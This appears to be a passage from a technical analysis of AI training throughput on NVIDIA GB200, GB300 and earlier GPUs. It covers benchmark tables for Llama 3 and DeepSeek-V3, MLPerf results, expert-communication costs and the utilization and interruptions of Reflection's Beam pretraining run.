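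The extra capacity did change how NVIDIA split the model. The June FP8 runs divide each matrix over 4 GPUs on both chips, but use 16 pipeline stages on the GB200 and 8 on the GB300. At the standard 18 bytes per parameter, with the optimizer data divided among the copies of the model, each GB300 needs about 95 GB before activations, and each GB200 needs 57 GB. A GB200 could hold the 95 GB, but would have only about 90 GB left for activations.

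Shorter pipelines don't explain the GB300's advantage. The GB300 cluster uses half as many GPUs per copy of the model, so it runs 8 copies instead of 4, and each copy processes 192 sequences per step instead of 384. In a simple schedule, the GB300s would be idle for 3.5% of each step and the GB200s for 3.8%. If memory capacity raised the speed, it was probably by reducing recomputation, which NVIDIA's tables don't include.

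Runs with the same layout on both chips help separate the effect of memory capacity from other effects. The table includes fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices.

| Model and format | GB200, TFLOP/s | GB300, TFLOP/s | GB300 gain | Layout on the GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FP8, November 2025 | 1,622 | 1,933 | 19% | Same |
| Llama 3 70B, FP8, February 2026 | 1,956 | 2,353 | 20% | Same |
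| Llama 3 70B with LoRA, FP8, June 2026 | 1,731 | 2,086 | 21% | Same |
| Llama 3 70B, MXFP8, February 2026 | 1,724 | 2,157 | 25% | No tensor parallelism |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8, June 2026 | 2,129 | 2,646 | 24% | Half as many pipeline stages |
| Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4, February 2026 | 2,734 | 3,428 | 25% | Half as many pipeline stages |
| Llama 3 70B, NVFP4, February 2026 | 2,047 | 3,147 | 54% | No tensor or pipeline parallelism |

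With the same layout, the GB300 is about 20% faster. Memory capacity is unlikely to explain this for the smallest model, Llama 3 8B. On 8 GPUs, its weights, gradients and optimizer data take about 60 GB per GPU, which leaves ample room on either chip.

The GB300's 17% higher power limit is a better explanation, since large matrix products can use all the power a chip is allowed. Zand and colleagues found a 16% gain from a B200 to a B300 when both chips were near their power limits, which is consistent with this. Microsoft measured 7.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth on a GB200, 92% of the rating, but only 2,744 TFLOP/s of sustained FP8 arithmetic, 55% of the peak. Immature software may have lowered the arithmetic result, since matrix products usually come closer to the peak, but the result is also consistent with the GB200's rated arithmetic being harder to sustain than its rated bandwidth.

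Faster softmax adds little for the largest model. Attention makes up 4% of its FLOP, but about 8% of the arithmetic time in an FP8 run, because attention runs in BF16 at half the speed of FP8. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, NVIDIA found that the new exponential units made attention up to 1.3 times as fast, which would shorten the step by about 2%. Even if speed rose in proportion to the power limit, which is optimistic, power and softmax together would give a gain of about 19%, leaving around 5% to be explained by capacity and software.

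That remainder is too small to attribute confidently. For Llama 3 70B in FP8, the GB300's advantage with an unchanged layout ranged from 5% in November 2025 to 27% in April 2026, according to NVIDIA's earlier tables and its *Performance* for April. The comparison is good evidence that GB200s could run faster without more bandwidth, but it can't measure the separate effects of power, capacity and tuning to within a few percentage points.

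### Llama 3 70B without model splitting

The 54% gain for Llama 3 70B in NVFP4 looks like stronger evidence that memory capacity matters. The GB200 run splits each matrix across 2 GPUs and the layers across 4 pipeline stages. The GB300 run does neither and processes two sequences at a time instead of one.

Pipelining seems to have made little difference to throughput. In the previous release, the GB300 run used 4 pipeline stages and delivered 3,056 TFLOP/s. Throughput rose 3% when NVIDIA removed the stages, but the GB200 run also gained 2% between the same two releases with no change in layout. By April, NVIDIA had returned to 4 stages on the GB300 and reached 3,321 TFLOP/s, faster than the run without pipeline stages.

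Avoiding tensor parallelism may have helped more, by reducing communication. The benefit probably has little to do with HBM bandwidth, because even with the matrices split, the GB200's main feed-forward matrix product has an arithmetic intensity of about 5,700 FLOP per byte in NVFP4, well above the ridge point of 1,250.

Much of the 54% gap comes from an unusually slow GB200 run. The GB200 reaches 20% of its NVFP4 peak on the 70B model and 27% on the 405B model, while the GB300 reaches 21% and 23%. On the 70B model, the GB200 is only 5% faster in NVFP4 than in FP8, and its FP8 run uses no tensor or pipeline parallelism. A better NVFP4 layout for the GB200 might close part of the gap.

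Even a GB300 can't hold the whole 70B model in the usual way, because the weights and 32-bit gradients alone take 6 bytes per parameter, or 420 GB. The table lists no division of the weights for this run, but each GPU probably stores only a share of them and collects the rest layer by layer, as NVIDIA's FP8 runs do on both chips. A layout with no listed division therefore doesn't depend on the GB300's 288 GB, although the extra memory leaves more room for activations.

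The H200 is a cleaner test of memory because its ratings differ from the H100's only in bandwidth and capacity. In 2024, eight H200s fine-tuned Llama 2 70B with LoRA about 16% faster than eight H100s in MLPerf, according to NVIDIA. If the H200's 43% higher bandwidth alone caused this gain, bandwidth limited the H100s 46% of the time. Capacity could also have contributed, because a 70-billion-parameter model nearly fills an H100 even at one byte per weight. Memory clearly mattered in this test, but it is much scarcer when fine-tuning on eight GPUs than when pretraining on hundreds.

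### Gains from newer software

Software improved the speed of these dense models only slowly after late 2025. The following figures for Llama 3.1 405B are TFLOP/s per GPU and use the same batch size throughout:

| Release | H100, FP8 | GB200, FP8 | GB300, FP8 | GB200, NVFP4 | GB300, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | – | 2,053 | 2,522 | – | – |
| February 2026, first release | 784 | 2,004 | 2,495 | 2,716 | 3,365 |
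| February 2026, update | – | 2,063 | 2,585 | 2,734 | 3,428 |
| April 2026 | – | 2,126 | 2,615 | 2,866 | 3,594 |
| June 2026 | 822 | 2,129 | 2,646 | 2,944 | 3,575 |

FP8 throughput rose 4% on the GB200 and 5% on the GB300 in seven months. NVFP4 throughput rose 8% on the GB200 and 6% on the GB300 in the four months to June. Small declines between some releases suggest that differences of 1% or 2% mean little.

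An earlier GB200 result, from September 2025, was 1,840 TFLOP/s. The November figure is 12% higher, but NVIDIA also doubled the number of GPUs and raised the batch from 64 sequences to 1,536. The larger batch gives each copy of the model far more sequences to send through its pipeline, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better code.

These increases are small compared with the H100's gains on GPT-3 175B during 2024. Blackwell may have started closer to its practical limit because much of the earlier work carried over. MoE models gained much more from software in 2026. The June figures are the last in this series because NVIDIA's *Performance* for August 2026 has no Llama results.

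### Checking the results against MLPerf

MLPerf Training is a check on the Megatron Bridge tables because the industry consortium MLCommons sets its rules and reviews its results. It measures how long a model takes to reach a set level of quality, not throughput. The Llama 3.1 405B test trains on C4, a collection of web text, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. NVIDIA and its partners still tune their submissions heavily, and the runs last minutes or hours.

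The results below come from NVIDIA's accounts of rounds v5.0, v5.1 and v6.0, and the 512-GPU GB300 time comes from NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*. The 84-minute time is calculated from NVIDIA's reported 3.2-fold speedup over the H100.

| Round | Chips | Main format | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0, June 2025 | 512 H100s | FP8 | 269.1 | 2,296 |
| v5.0, June 2025 | 512 GB200s | FP8 | 121.1 | 1,033 |
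| v5.1, November 2025 | 512 GB200s | NVFP4 | about 84 | about 720 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 512 GB300s | NVFP4 | 64.6 | 551 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 2,560 GB200s | NVFP4 | 18.8 | 802 |
| v5.1, November 2025 | 5,120 GB200s | NVFP4 | 10.0 | 853 |
| v6.0, June 2026 | 8,192 GB200s | Not stated | 7.07 | 965 |

At 512 GPUs, the GB300 in NVFP4 was 4.2 times as fast as the H100 in FP8, close to the 4.4 times in the Megatron Bridge tables. The GB200 in FP8 was only 2.2 times as fast as the H100, compared with 2.6 times in the tables. One likely reason is that the H100s ran faster than they did in Megatron Bridge. NVIDIA reports up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per GB200 in that round. If the 512-GPU run reached that speed, the H100s delivered about 880 TFLOP/s each, more than the 784 to 822 in Megatron Bridge. SemiAnalysis measured 851 on H100s. Against that baseline, the June Megatron Bridge results make the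 GB200 in FP8 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and the GB300 in NVFP4 4.2 times as fast.

Moving to NVFP4 also gives similar gains in both sets of tests. Between MLPerf v5.0 and v5.1, NVIDIA increased performance per GB200 by 42% on clusters of about 2,500 GPUs, slightly more than the 33% to 38% gain from switching from FP8 to NVFP4 in Megatron Bridge. The MLPerf gain includes other software improvements, but the NVFP4 submissions ran their last few steps in the slower FP8 format to recover accuracy.

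With both chips using NVFP4, the GB300 led the GB200 by about 30% in v5.1. For v6.0, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports a lead of up to 60% across the benchmarks and attributes it to NVFP4 compute, memory capacity and the power limit. The lead varies widely on smaller models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 29% with 8 GPUs, 93% with 32 and 33% with 64, according to charts reproduced in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight*. Hardware alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern, so some of the GB200 submissions were probably less well tuned.

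The larger clusters finished sooner but used more GPU time. NVIDIA reports a scaling efficiency of 85% from 512 to 5,120 GB200s. Microsoft's 8,192-GPU run used 13% more GPU-hours than the 5,120-GPU run. Yet Microsoft found that its step time stayed at 1.27 seconds when it went from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs with the same work per GPU. Adding GPUs this way enlarges the batch, and larger batches usually need more tokens to reach the same quality. Some of the extra GPU time may therefore come from training on more tokens rather than lower MFU.

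## DeepSeek-V3 training benchmarks across chips and network layouts

MoE models train at lower utilization than dense ones, but newer chips and software have raised it more. On Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's benchmarks of February 2026 put the H100 at 40% of its FP8 peak and the GB200 at 41%. On DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reached 17% in September 2025, and by June 2026 the GB200 had reached 26% and the GB300 33%. (DeepSeek gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters. NVIDIA's total of 685 billion includes an extra module that learns to predict one token further ahead.)

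Much of the rise came from software, and much of the rest came from the larger NVLink domain. Comparing two pairs of chips with identical HBM helps separate these effects from that of memory.

### DeepSeek's run on 2,048 H800s

The Chinese company DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-V3 around the H800, whose NVLink is slower than the H100's because of export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's NVLink speed as 400 GB per second in both directions combined, compared with 900 for the H100. In practice, each GPU could send about 160 GB per second over NVLink and 40 GB per second over the network between servers.

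DeepSeek adapted the model to these links. Eight servers, with 64 GPUs in total, shared the 256 experts in each layer. A token goes to eight experts, which could be in eight different servers, so DeepSeek restricted the router to experts in at most four. Each token crosses the network once per server, and NVLink carries it to any other GPUs there that need it. The four-server limit halves the worst-case network traffic. DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which the slower NVLink would have affected most.

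DeepSeek's FP8 recipe gives a separate scale factor to every 128 activations and to every 128 × 128 block of weights. In tests on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy relative to BF16 was below 0.25%. But the Tensor Cores in Hopper chips can't apply such fine-grained scale factors, so partial results must move to the general-purpose cores to be scaled, which slows the matrix products. Blackwell's Tensor Cores apply MXFP8 scale factors themselves.

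The cluster trained on 272.8 billion tokens per day, or 1,542 per second per GPU. At 250 GFLOP per token, each GPU delivered 385 TFLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues report this as 38.9% MFU against the BF16 peak, counting half of the attention term. Counting all of it raises the figures to 432 TFLOP/s and 43.7% MFU. Against the FP8 peak, 385 TFLOP/s is 19.5% MFU.

Each step took 19.9 seconds and processed about 63 million tokens. Pipeline idle time took up 2.06 seconds, or 10%, and the optimizer 0.29 seconds. HBM traffic accounts for almost none of the optimizer's time. Moving 30 bytes per parameter, with the parameters divided evenly over 2,048 GPUs, would take about 3 milliseconds at full bandwidth. Most of the remaining optimizer time was probably communication.

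The totals for the whole run support the measured speed. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours, or an average of 1,475 tokens per second per GPU. This is only 4% below the measured speed, even though the GPU-hours include any interruptions and appear to cover later training stages too.

### NVIDIA's results by date

The next table gives delivered TFLOP/s per GPU, with the share of the dense FP8 peak in brackets. Most of the figures come from NVIDIA's Megatron Bridge tables, and the March 2026 row comes from NVIDIA's report on its training library. The H100 runs used 1,024 GPUs. The dated GB200 and GB300 runs used 256 GPUs, and those from November 2025 on used MXFP8.

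| Date | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early result, undated | – | 606 (12%) | – |
| September 2025 | 338 (17%) | 899 (18%) | – |
| November 2025 | – | 1,003 (20%) | 1,088 (22%) |
| February 2026 | – | 1,046 (21%) | 1,219 (24%) |
| March 2026 | 368 (19%) | 1,048 (21%) | 1,233 (25%) |
| June 2026 | – | 1,280 (26%) | 1,640 (33%) |
| August 2026 | – | 1,276 (26%) | 1,635 (33%) |

The training setup differs slightly between runs. The November results omit the extra prediction module, which adds about 4% to the FLOP per token. The September GB200 run used a different FP8 recipe. With a separate scale factor for every 32 × 32 block of values, the GB200 delivered only 738 TFLOP/s. The September run could also drop tokens when too many went to the same expert, while later runs process every token.

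The H100 results are a weak baseline. Even in March 2026, NVIDIA's H100s processed 1,412 tokens per second each, 8% fewer than DeepSeek's H800s, which have less than half the NVLink speed. DeepSeek wrote its software for this one model, while NVIDIA's library has to support many. In June 2026, a GB300 processed 4.5 times as many tokens per second as an H100 in NVIDIA's best result, but 4.1 times as many as each of DeepSeek's H800s.

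NVIDIA's runs also have an advantage over real training, because the benchmark forces the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts. In a real run some experts are more popular, and the other GPUs must wait for the one with the most tokens. If experts took 40% of a step and the busiest GPU had 25% more tokens than average, the step would take 10% longer. But the slowdown need not be large. DeepSeek's run used real routing, with a method that balances the load during training, and it still averaged a higher speed than NVIDIA's H100 benchmark.

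### How much of the "3x" gain came from the chip

NVIDIA announced a record 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB300s, compared it with 606 on "earlier" GB200s, and described the difference as about three times the throughput "in a single generation." The ratio is 2.7, and most of the gain comes from changes made after the GB200 result. By June 2026, NVIDIA had raised the GB200 to 1,280 TFLOP/s, 2.1 times the earlier figure. With the software of that date, the GB300 was only about 1.3 times as fast as the GB200.

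The factor of 2.1 may reflect more than better code, since NVIDIA doesn't give the date, number format or settings of the 606 result. The evidence is clearer for the GB300, where NVIDIA reports a gain of 1.5 times in six months on unchanged hardware. That matches the rise from 1,088 to 1,640 TFLOP/s in its tables.

MLPerf results from June 2026 support the view that the chip has a small effect on training speed. According to charts reproduced by the hardware news site Wccftech, 256 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required quality in 27.6 minutes and 256 GB200s took 33.4, which makes the GB300s 21% faster. At 8,192 GPUs the difference was 65%, but CoreWeave ran the GB300s and NVIDIA ran the GB200s, so the networks and tuning may have differed as well.

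The GB300 and GB200 have the same HBM bandwidth, so bandwidth can't explain the GB300's lead. Its larger HBM capacity probably explains some of it. In the March tests, the GB300 run recomputed nothing, while the GB200 run recomputed part of the feed-forward layers. In the June tests, the GB300 run used half as many pipeline stages as the GB200 run. The GB300's higher power limit should also help, as it did on Llama. The GB300's lead grew from 8% in November to 28% in June, perhaps because faster software reduced the time both chips spent waiting for the CPU.

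Several software changes reduced those waits. In dropless training, the number of tokens for each expert is known only after the router has run. The CPU previously needed these counts before it could launch the next kernels, so the GPU had to wait. NVIDIA wrote kernels that read the counts directly from GPU memory, which also allowed more of the training step to be replayed with CUDA Graphs. Together with further kernel fusion, this sped up DeepSeek-V3 training by more than 8%. NVIDIA also moved attention from 16-bit arithmetic to MXFP8.

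Software still makes a large difference on a given chip. NVIDIA reports that JAX, Google's machine learning framework, reached 1,025 TFLOP/s per GPU on the GB300 after a nearly tenfold improvement in six months. This throughput is 62% of the record set with NVIDIA's own library.

### All-to-all communication between experts

When an MoE layer's experts are on different GPUs, the GPUs must exchange data twice in each pass. In the forward pass, the first exchange, called dispatch, sends each token's 7,168 values to the GPUs that hold the eight experts the router chose for it. The second, called combine, returns the experts' results. Both are all-to-all exchanges, since every GPU may have tokens for every other. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers, so the forward pass involves 116 exchanges and the backward pass another 116.

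If a GPU processes a sequence of 4,096 tokens in BF16, one exchange involves

4,096 tokens × 8 experts × 7,168 values × 2 bytes = 470 MB

When 64 GPUs in eight servers share the experts, about seven-eighths of this 470 MB goes to other servers. Sending that portion at 50 GB per second, the nominal speed of each H100's network link, takes 8.2 milliseconds, while reading all 470 MB from HBM takes 0.14 milliseconds. The network is therefore far more likely than HBM to limit this part of the step.

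NVIDIA timed the dispatch at 9.2 milliseconds on 64 H100s with standard software, close to this estimate. Its HybridEP software, which avoids sending duplicate copies of a token to the same server, took 4.6. The following HybridEP times are in milliseconds:

| GPUs sharing the experts | H100 dispatch | H100 combine | GB200 dispatch | GB200 combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
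| 16 | 1.49 | 1.69 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 3.06 | 3.09 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 4.63 | 4.40 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Going from 8 to 64 GPUs makes the two exchanges take seven times as long on H100s, because most of the data now leaves the server. On GB200s they take about twice as long, because all 64 GPUs are in one NVLink domain.

Each layer has little computation to overlap with this traffic. The forward pass requires about 83 GFLOP per token over 61 layers, or 5.6 TFLOP per layer for 4,096 tokens. At peak FP8 speed, an H100 would need 2.8 milliseconds for this computation and 9.0 milliseconds for the two exchanges. A GB200 would need 1.1 and 1.4 milliseconds. Real computation is much slower than the peak, but communication would still take up a large part of an H100's step if the GPU had to wait for it. NVIDIA puts this share at nearly half with standard software and 30–40% with DeepEP, DeepSeek's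 optimized communication software.

H100 runs therefore overlap the exchanges with other work. The software pairs the forward pass of one sequence with the backward pass of another, so the GPU can compute on one while the other's tokens are in transit. It also delays calculating weight gradients, which no exchange depends on, to fill the remaining gaps. This cuts the communication that doesn't overlap with computation to under 5% of the step.

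Overlapping communication with computation requires extra memory for buffers, and the communication code occupies 20 of the H100's 132 streaming multiprocessors, which NVIDIA says makes matrix products about 20% less efficient. DeepSeek likewise allocated up to 20 multiprocessors on each H800 to communication. An MFU of 19% can therefore reflect a network limit even when a profile shows few pauses for communication.

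GB200s need no such overlap in NVIDIA's setup, where the main limit became how fast the CPU could launch kernels. HBM bandwidth still matters for sorting tokens by expert before and after the exchanges, but NVIDIA says routing and sorting combined take only about 9% of a layer's time after optimization.

### B200 and GB200 as a test of the network

The B200 and GB200 have the same HBM but NVLink domains of different sizes, and so do the B300 and GB300. The update that NVIDIA published in February 2026 has results for all four, using 256 GPUs, MXFP8 and the same batch of 4,096 sequences:

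| Chip | NVLink domain | GPUs sharing the experts | Pipeline stages | Delivered TFLOP/s | MFU (FP8 peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 725 | 16.1% |
| GB200 | 72 | 64 | 4 | 1,046 | 20.9% |
| B300 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 806 | 17.9% |
| GB300 | 72 | 32 | 2 | 1,219 | 24.4% |

The GB200 is 44% faster than the B200, and the GB300 is 51% faster than the B300. The rack versions also have 11% higher FP8 peaks. Dividing the speedups by 1.11 leaves gains of 30% and 36% that neither HBM nor peak compute can explain.

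The two kinds of system also have different CPUs and power limits, but these differences seem to matter little. In the same release, NVIDIA trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller MoE model, on 8 GPUs of each type, so all the traffic stayed inside an 8-GPU domain. The GB200 delivered 607 TFLOP/s and the B200 614, while the GB300 was 3% faster than the B300. These results suggest that the network accounts for most of the difference on DeepSeek-V3, and that the adjustment for the higher peak may even be too large.

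An unplanned comparison using GPT-OSS 120B, an MoE model from OpenAI, shows more directly how much throughput drops when communication leaves the NVLink domain. In the first February release, NVIDIA spread the model's experts over 64 GPUs on both the B200 and the GB200. The GB200 delivered 428 TFLOP/s in BF16, while the B200 delivered only 219. In the update, NVIDIA kept the experts within groups of 8 GPUs on the B200, and its throughput rose to 373. The GB200 stayed at 428, so general software improvements are unlikely to explain the B200's 70% gain.

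But keeping DeepSeek-V3's experts within a server leaves GPUs idle for more of each step. Each B200 has to hold 32 experts per layer, compared with 4 on a GB200, so the model needs 16 pipeline stages to fit in memory instead of 4. In a simple schedule, each of the 16 copies of the model processes 256 sequences, and its GPUs are idle for 15 ÷ (256 + 15) = 5.5% of the step. The GB200s, with 4 stages, 64 sequences per copy and four groups of layers per GPU, are idle for about 1.2%.

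In the smaller group, each expert also receives about 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 8,192, which lowers its arithmetic intensity. HBM traffic may therefore cause part of the B200's disadvantage. The GB200 has no more HBM bandwidth than the B200, so that part of its advantage would come from needing less.

Domain size also affects how much of Blackwell's peak compute translates into higher training throughput. Compared with the March H100 result, the B200 delivers 2.0 times the throughput with 2.3 times the peak, so utilization falls. The GB200 delivers 2.8 times the throughput with 2.5 times the peak, so utilization rises. The GB200's throughput gain also exceeds the 2.4-fold increase in HBM bandwidth.

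### BF16 compared with MXFP8

Doubling the peak by changing the number format had a much smaller effect. NVIDIA's November 2025 release includes both formats:

| Chip | BF16 TFLOP/s | MFU (BF16 peak) | MXFP8 TFLOP/s | MFU (FP8 peak) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 782 | 31.3% | 1,003 | 20.1% | 28% |
| GB300 | 961 | 38.4% | 1,088 | 21.8% | 13% |

The GB300 comparison is cleaner because both runs use the same layout. Doubling the speed of 23% of the BF16 step and leaving the rest unchanged would produce the 13% gain. Matrix products probably take up more than 23% of the step, since converting to MXFP8 adds work and small products speed up less than twofold.

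On the GB200, the BF16 run spread the experts over 64 GPUs with 4 pipeline stages, while the MXFP8 run used 32 GPUs and 8 stages, so part of the 28% gain may come from the layout. NVIDIA's March report lists a faster BF16 result of 857 TFLOP/s, which reduces the gain to 22%, though the layouts again differ. MXFP8 also saves memory, which could help more on the GB200 than on the GB300, which has 50% more capacity.

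The small gain from MXFP8 is evidence against HBM bandwidth as the main limit on the expert matrix products. MXFP8 halves the bytes in their weights and inputs and doubles peak compute throughput, so a step made up mostly of these products should speed up considerably whether bandwidth or compute limited it. The result is weaker evidence about operations that keep their data in 16 bits, where memory traffic and launch delays could both matter.

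NVIDIA's tables have no NVFP4 result for DeepSeek-V3, but they include results for Nemotron 3 Super, one of the company's own MoE models. In the August 2026 release, that model reaches 831 TFLOP/s in MXFP8 and 864 in NVFP4 on 64 GB300s, a gain of 4%, although NVFP4 triples the chip's peak throughput. On GB200s, where NVFP4 doubles the peak, the gain is 2%. The same switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic raised throughput on Llama 3.1 405B by more than a third.

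## Reflection's Beam run on 6,144 GB300 GPUs

The benchmark runs on the GB300 used at most a few thousand GPUs and left out failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives figures for a complete pretraining run on the same chip. Beam is an MoE model with 501 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23.4 billion. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 64 GPUs in each of 96 NVL72 racks. Weights and activations were mostly in BF16, so the run did not use the GB300's much higher FP8 and NVFP4 peaks.

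### Utilization by training stage

After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam further on longer sequences, a stage it calls midtraining. The table converts each reported MFU to delivered throughput.

| Stage | Tokens | MFU (2,250 TFLOP/s BF16 peak) | Delivered TFLOP/s per GPU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, steady state | – | 21% | 472 | – |
| Pretraining, average over executed steps | 23.8 trillion | 18% | 405 | 77.0% |
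| Midtraining, 32K sequences | 850 billion | 13.7% | 308 | 81.3% |
| Midtraining, 512K sequences | 100 billion | 7.7% | 173 | 86.1% |

The 2,250 TFLOP/s peak is Reflection's figure for a version of the chip called the B300 Max-Q. NVIDIA's rack specifications list 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GB300, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the same peak for the GB200. With a 2,500 TFLOP/s peak, Beam's steady-state MFU would be 19%.

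Each GB300 delivered 472 TFLOP/s, only 18% more than the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta got from an H100 with Llama 3 405B, although the GB300 has at least 2.3 times the BF16 peak and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Llama 3 is a dense model, so ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter MoE model is a closer match to Beam. Beam's throughput per GPU was 1.7 times the 276 TFLOP/s that ByteDance reached on 1,440 H800s, but about half of what NVIDIA's BF16 benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 reached on 256 GB300s.

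The MFU for 512K sequences is low partly because Reflection counts 6 FLOP per active parameter and leaves out attention, which it estimates at about 2% of the total in pretraining. At 512K, attention can take more compute than the rest of the model. About one in six of Beam's 52 layers is global, meaning it attends to the whole document, and the others attend only to the last 512 tokens. If a single document filled the sequence, attention in nine global layers would need about 174 GFLOP per token, compared with 140 for the rest of the model. Including it would raise the MFU from 7.7% to about 17%. Most sequences probably hold several shorter documents, so the true figure is somewhere in between.

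Counting attention FLOPs would raise the MFU at 32K from 13.7% to 15% at most, which is too little to explain the drop. A larger cluster can't explain it either, because the published tokens, durations and goodput imply that this stage used only about 1,900 GPUs. One possible cause is uneven routing. Reflection switched off its expert-balancing methods during midtraining so that experts could specialize, which may have left some GPUs waiting for the busiest ones.

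### Interruptions and the slow return to full speed

The pretraining job recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. Goodput was 73.2% over the first four-fifths of the steps. Reflection then relaunched the job with accumulated fixes, including better hardware fault detection and a different checkpoint frequency, and goodput rose to 92.3%.

The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first training step. Detecting the failure, stopping the job and rescheduling it took 5.5 minutes, and starting the trainer took 4.2. Each restart also lost the steps since the last checkpoint. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, or roughly every 10 to 12 minutes, so the average loss should have been about 6 minutes of training. Together, the restart time and lost training come to about 27 hours for 103 restarts.

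Yet 23% of the run's 20.2 effective days is 111 hours. Most of the lost time must therefore have come from a minority of much longer outages, which a median restart time does not capture. Reflection describes several possible causes from its operations, including power failures that took down the whole fleet and a bug in NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, that left jobs hanging after a network card failed.

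Restarted jobs also ran slowly at first. MFU took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its usual level and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the job crashed again before MFU recovered. Reflection estimates that a typical restart takes roughly an hour, but the GPUs were training at reduced speed for most of that time. If MFU rose in a straight line from zero, the training lost during the recovery would equal about 20 minutes at full speed.

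These slow steps count as productive in goodput, so the loss lowers MFU instead. Reflection gives this loss as the main reason for the gap between 21% and 18%. To explain the whole gap, each restart would have to lose the equivalent of about 31 minutes of full-speed training, somewhat more than the straight-line estimate. Rounding in the published percentages could explain much of that difference, as could a few very slow climbs.

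### Checking the reported figures

The model's size, token count and running time give an independent estimate of average utilization:

computation = 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion = 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP

rated capacity = 6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 21.9 × 86,400 = 2.62 × 10^25 FLOP

The ratio is 12.8% over the full 21.9 days, while multiplying the reported 18% MFU by 77% goodput gives 13.9%. The small difference is probably because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Over the remaining 20.2 days, the ratio is also 13.9%. This suggests that the 77% applies to the shorter period, although Reflection lists it next to the full 21.9 days.

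The introduction to Reflection's report gives 21% MFU "after accounting for restarts" and 92.3% goodput toward the end of the run. Their product, 19.4%, overstates average utilization by 40%, because the 21% excludes the slow restarts and the 92.3% covers only the last 3.4 days, as the report's table shows.

The same calculation for the last 3.4 days, which covered a fifth of the tokens, gives 16.5% of the rated capacity. Dividing by 92.3% goodput gives an average MFU of about 18%, no higher than in the rest of the run. This makes sense if interruptions stayed about as frequent but wasted less time. Reflection says that their frequency depended more on the cluster than on its software, and that it concentrated on reducing the time lost to each one.

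Averaged over the full 21.9 days, each GB300 delivered 287 TFLOP/s. Meta's H100s averaged 342 TFLOP/s over all the GPU-hours of Llama 3 405B. These averages show how much of a newer chip's advantage a run can lose to its number format, model design and reliability, though the models are too different for a direct comparison of the chips.

### Where the time in a step may have gone

Reflection gives no full breakdown of its step time, but the published details are enough for a rough one. The learning-rate warm-up covered 178.5 billion tokens in 3,547 steps, so each step processed 50.3 million tokens, or 8,192 per GPU. If the batch stayed at that size, a step took about 2.4 seconds at 21% MFU.

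The next table estimates how long parts of a step would take at the hardware's full rated speed. It assumes that the 64 GPUs in each rack held one complete copy of the model and shared all its experts. Some of this work can run at the same time, so the rows don't add up to the step time.

| Work per step | Rated speed | Seconds | Share of a 2.4-second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model arithmetic in BF16 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | 0.51 | 21% |
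| Exchanging gradients and weights between racks | 50 GB/s | 0.63–0.94 | 26–39% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 900 GB/s (NVLink) | 0.15–0.22 | 6–9% |
| Normalization and residual additions | 8 TB/s (HBM) | 0.03 | 1.3% |
| Optimizer update | 8 TB/s (HBM) | 0.0003 | 0.01% |

**The network between racks** looks like the largest potential bottleneck. Each GPU would hold about 7.8 billion parameters. In every step, it would have to combine their gradients with those from the 95 other copies of the model and collect the updated weights. This would take about 31 GB of traffic in BF16, or 47 GB with 32-bit gradients. A layout that spread each copy over several racks would reduce the traffic. The traffic doesn't depend on how many tokens a GPU processes, so it takes a smaller share of the step time when batches are large. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 benchmark processed about 65,000 tokens per GPU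 in each step, eight times as many as Beam, which could explain a good part of the benchmark's twofold lead.

Reflection overlapped this exchange with computation, which works only if the communication code has enough of the chip's multiprocessors to run on. At first, a normalization kernel from NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library occupied so many of them that communication stalled. Replacing it with another NVIDIA kernel shortened the step by 10%. Without this gain, the 21% MFU would have been about 19%. The new kernel also ran faster than the old one, so not all of the 10% came from better communication.

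**NVLink.** Reflection kept its tensor and expert parallelism inside one rack, where NVLink carries 900 GB per second in each direction. The lower estimate in the table assumes all values travel in 16 bits. Reflection sums the experts' results in 32 bits, and if it also sends them that way, the exchanges take about 50% longer. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), which presents a single fused kernel for MoE layers on NVL72 racks, expects communication to limit Rubin more than the GB300, because Rubin has 3.5 times the FP8 compute but only 1.67 times the NVLink bandwidth. The balance between compute and bandwidth would change little for a BF16 run like Beam's, since Rubin's BF16 peak is 1.6 times the GB300's.

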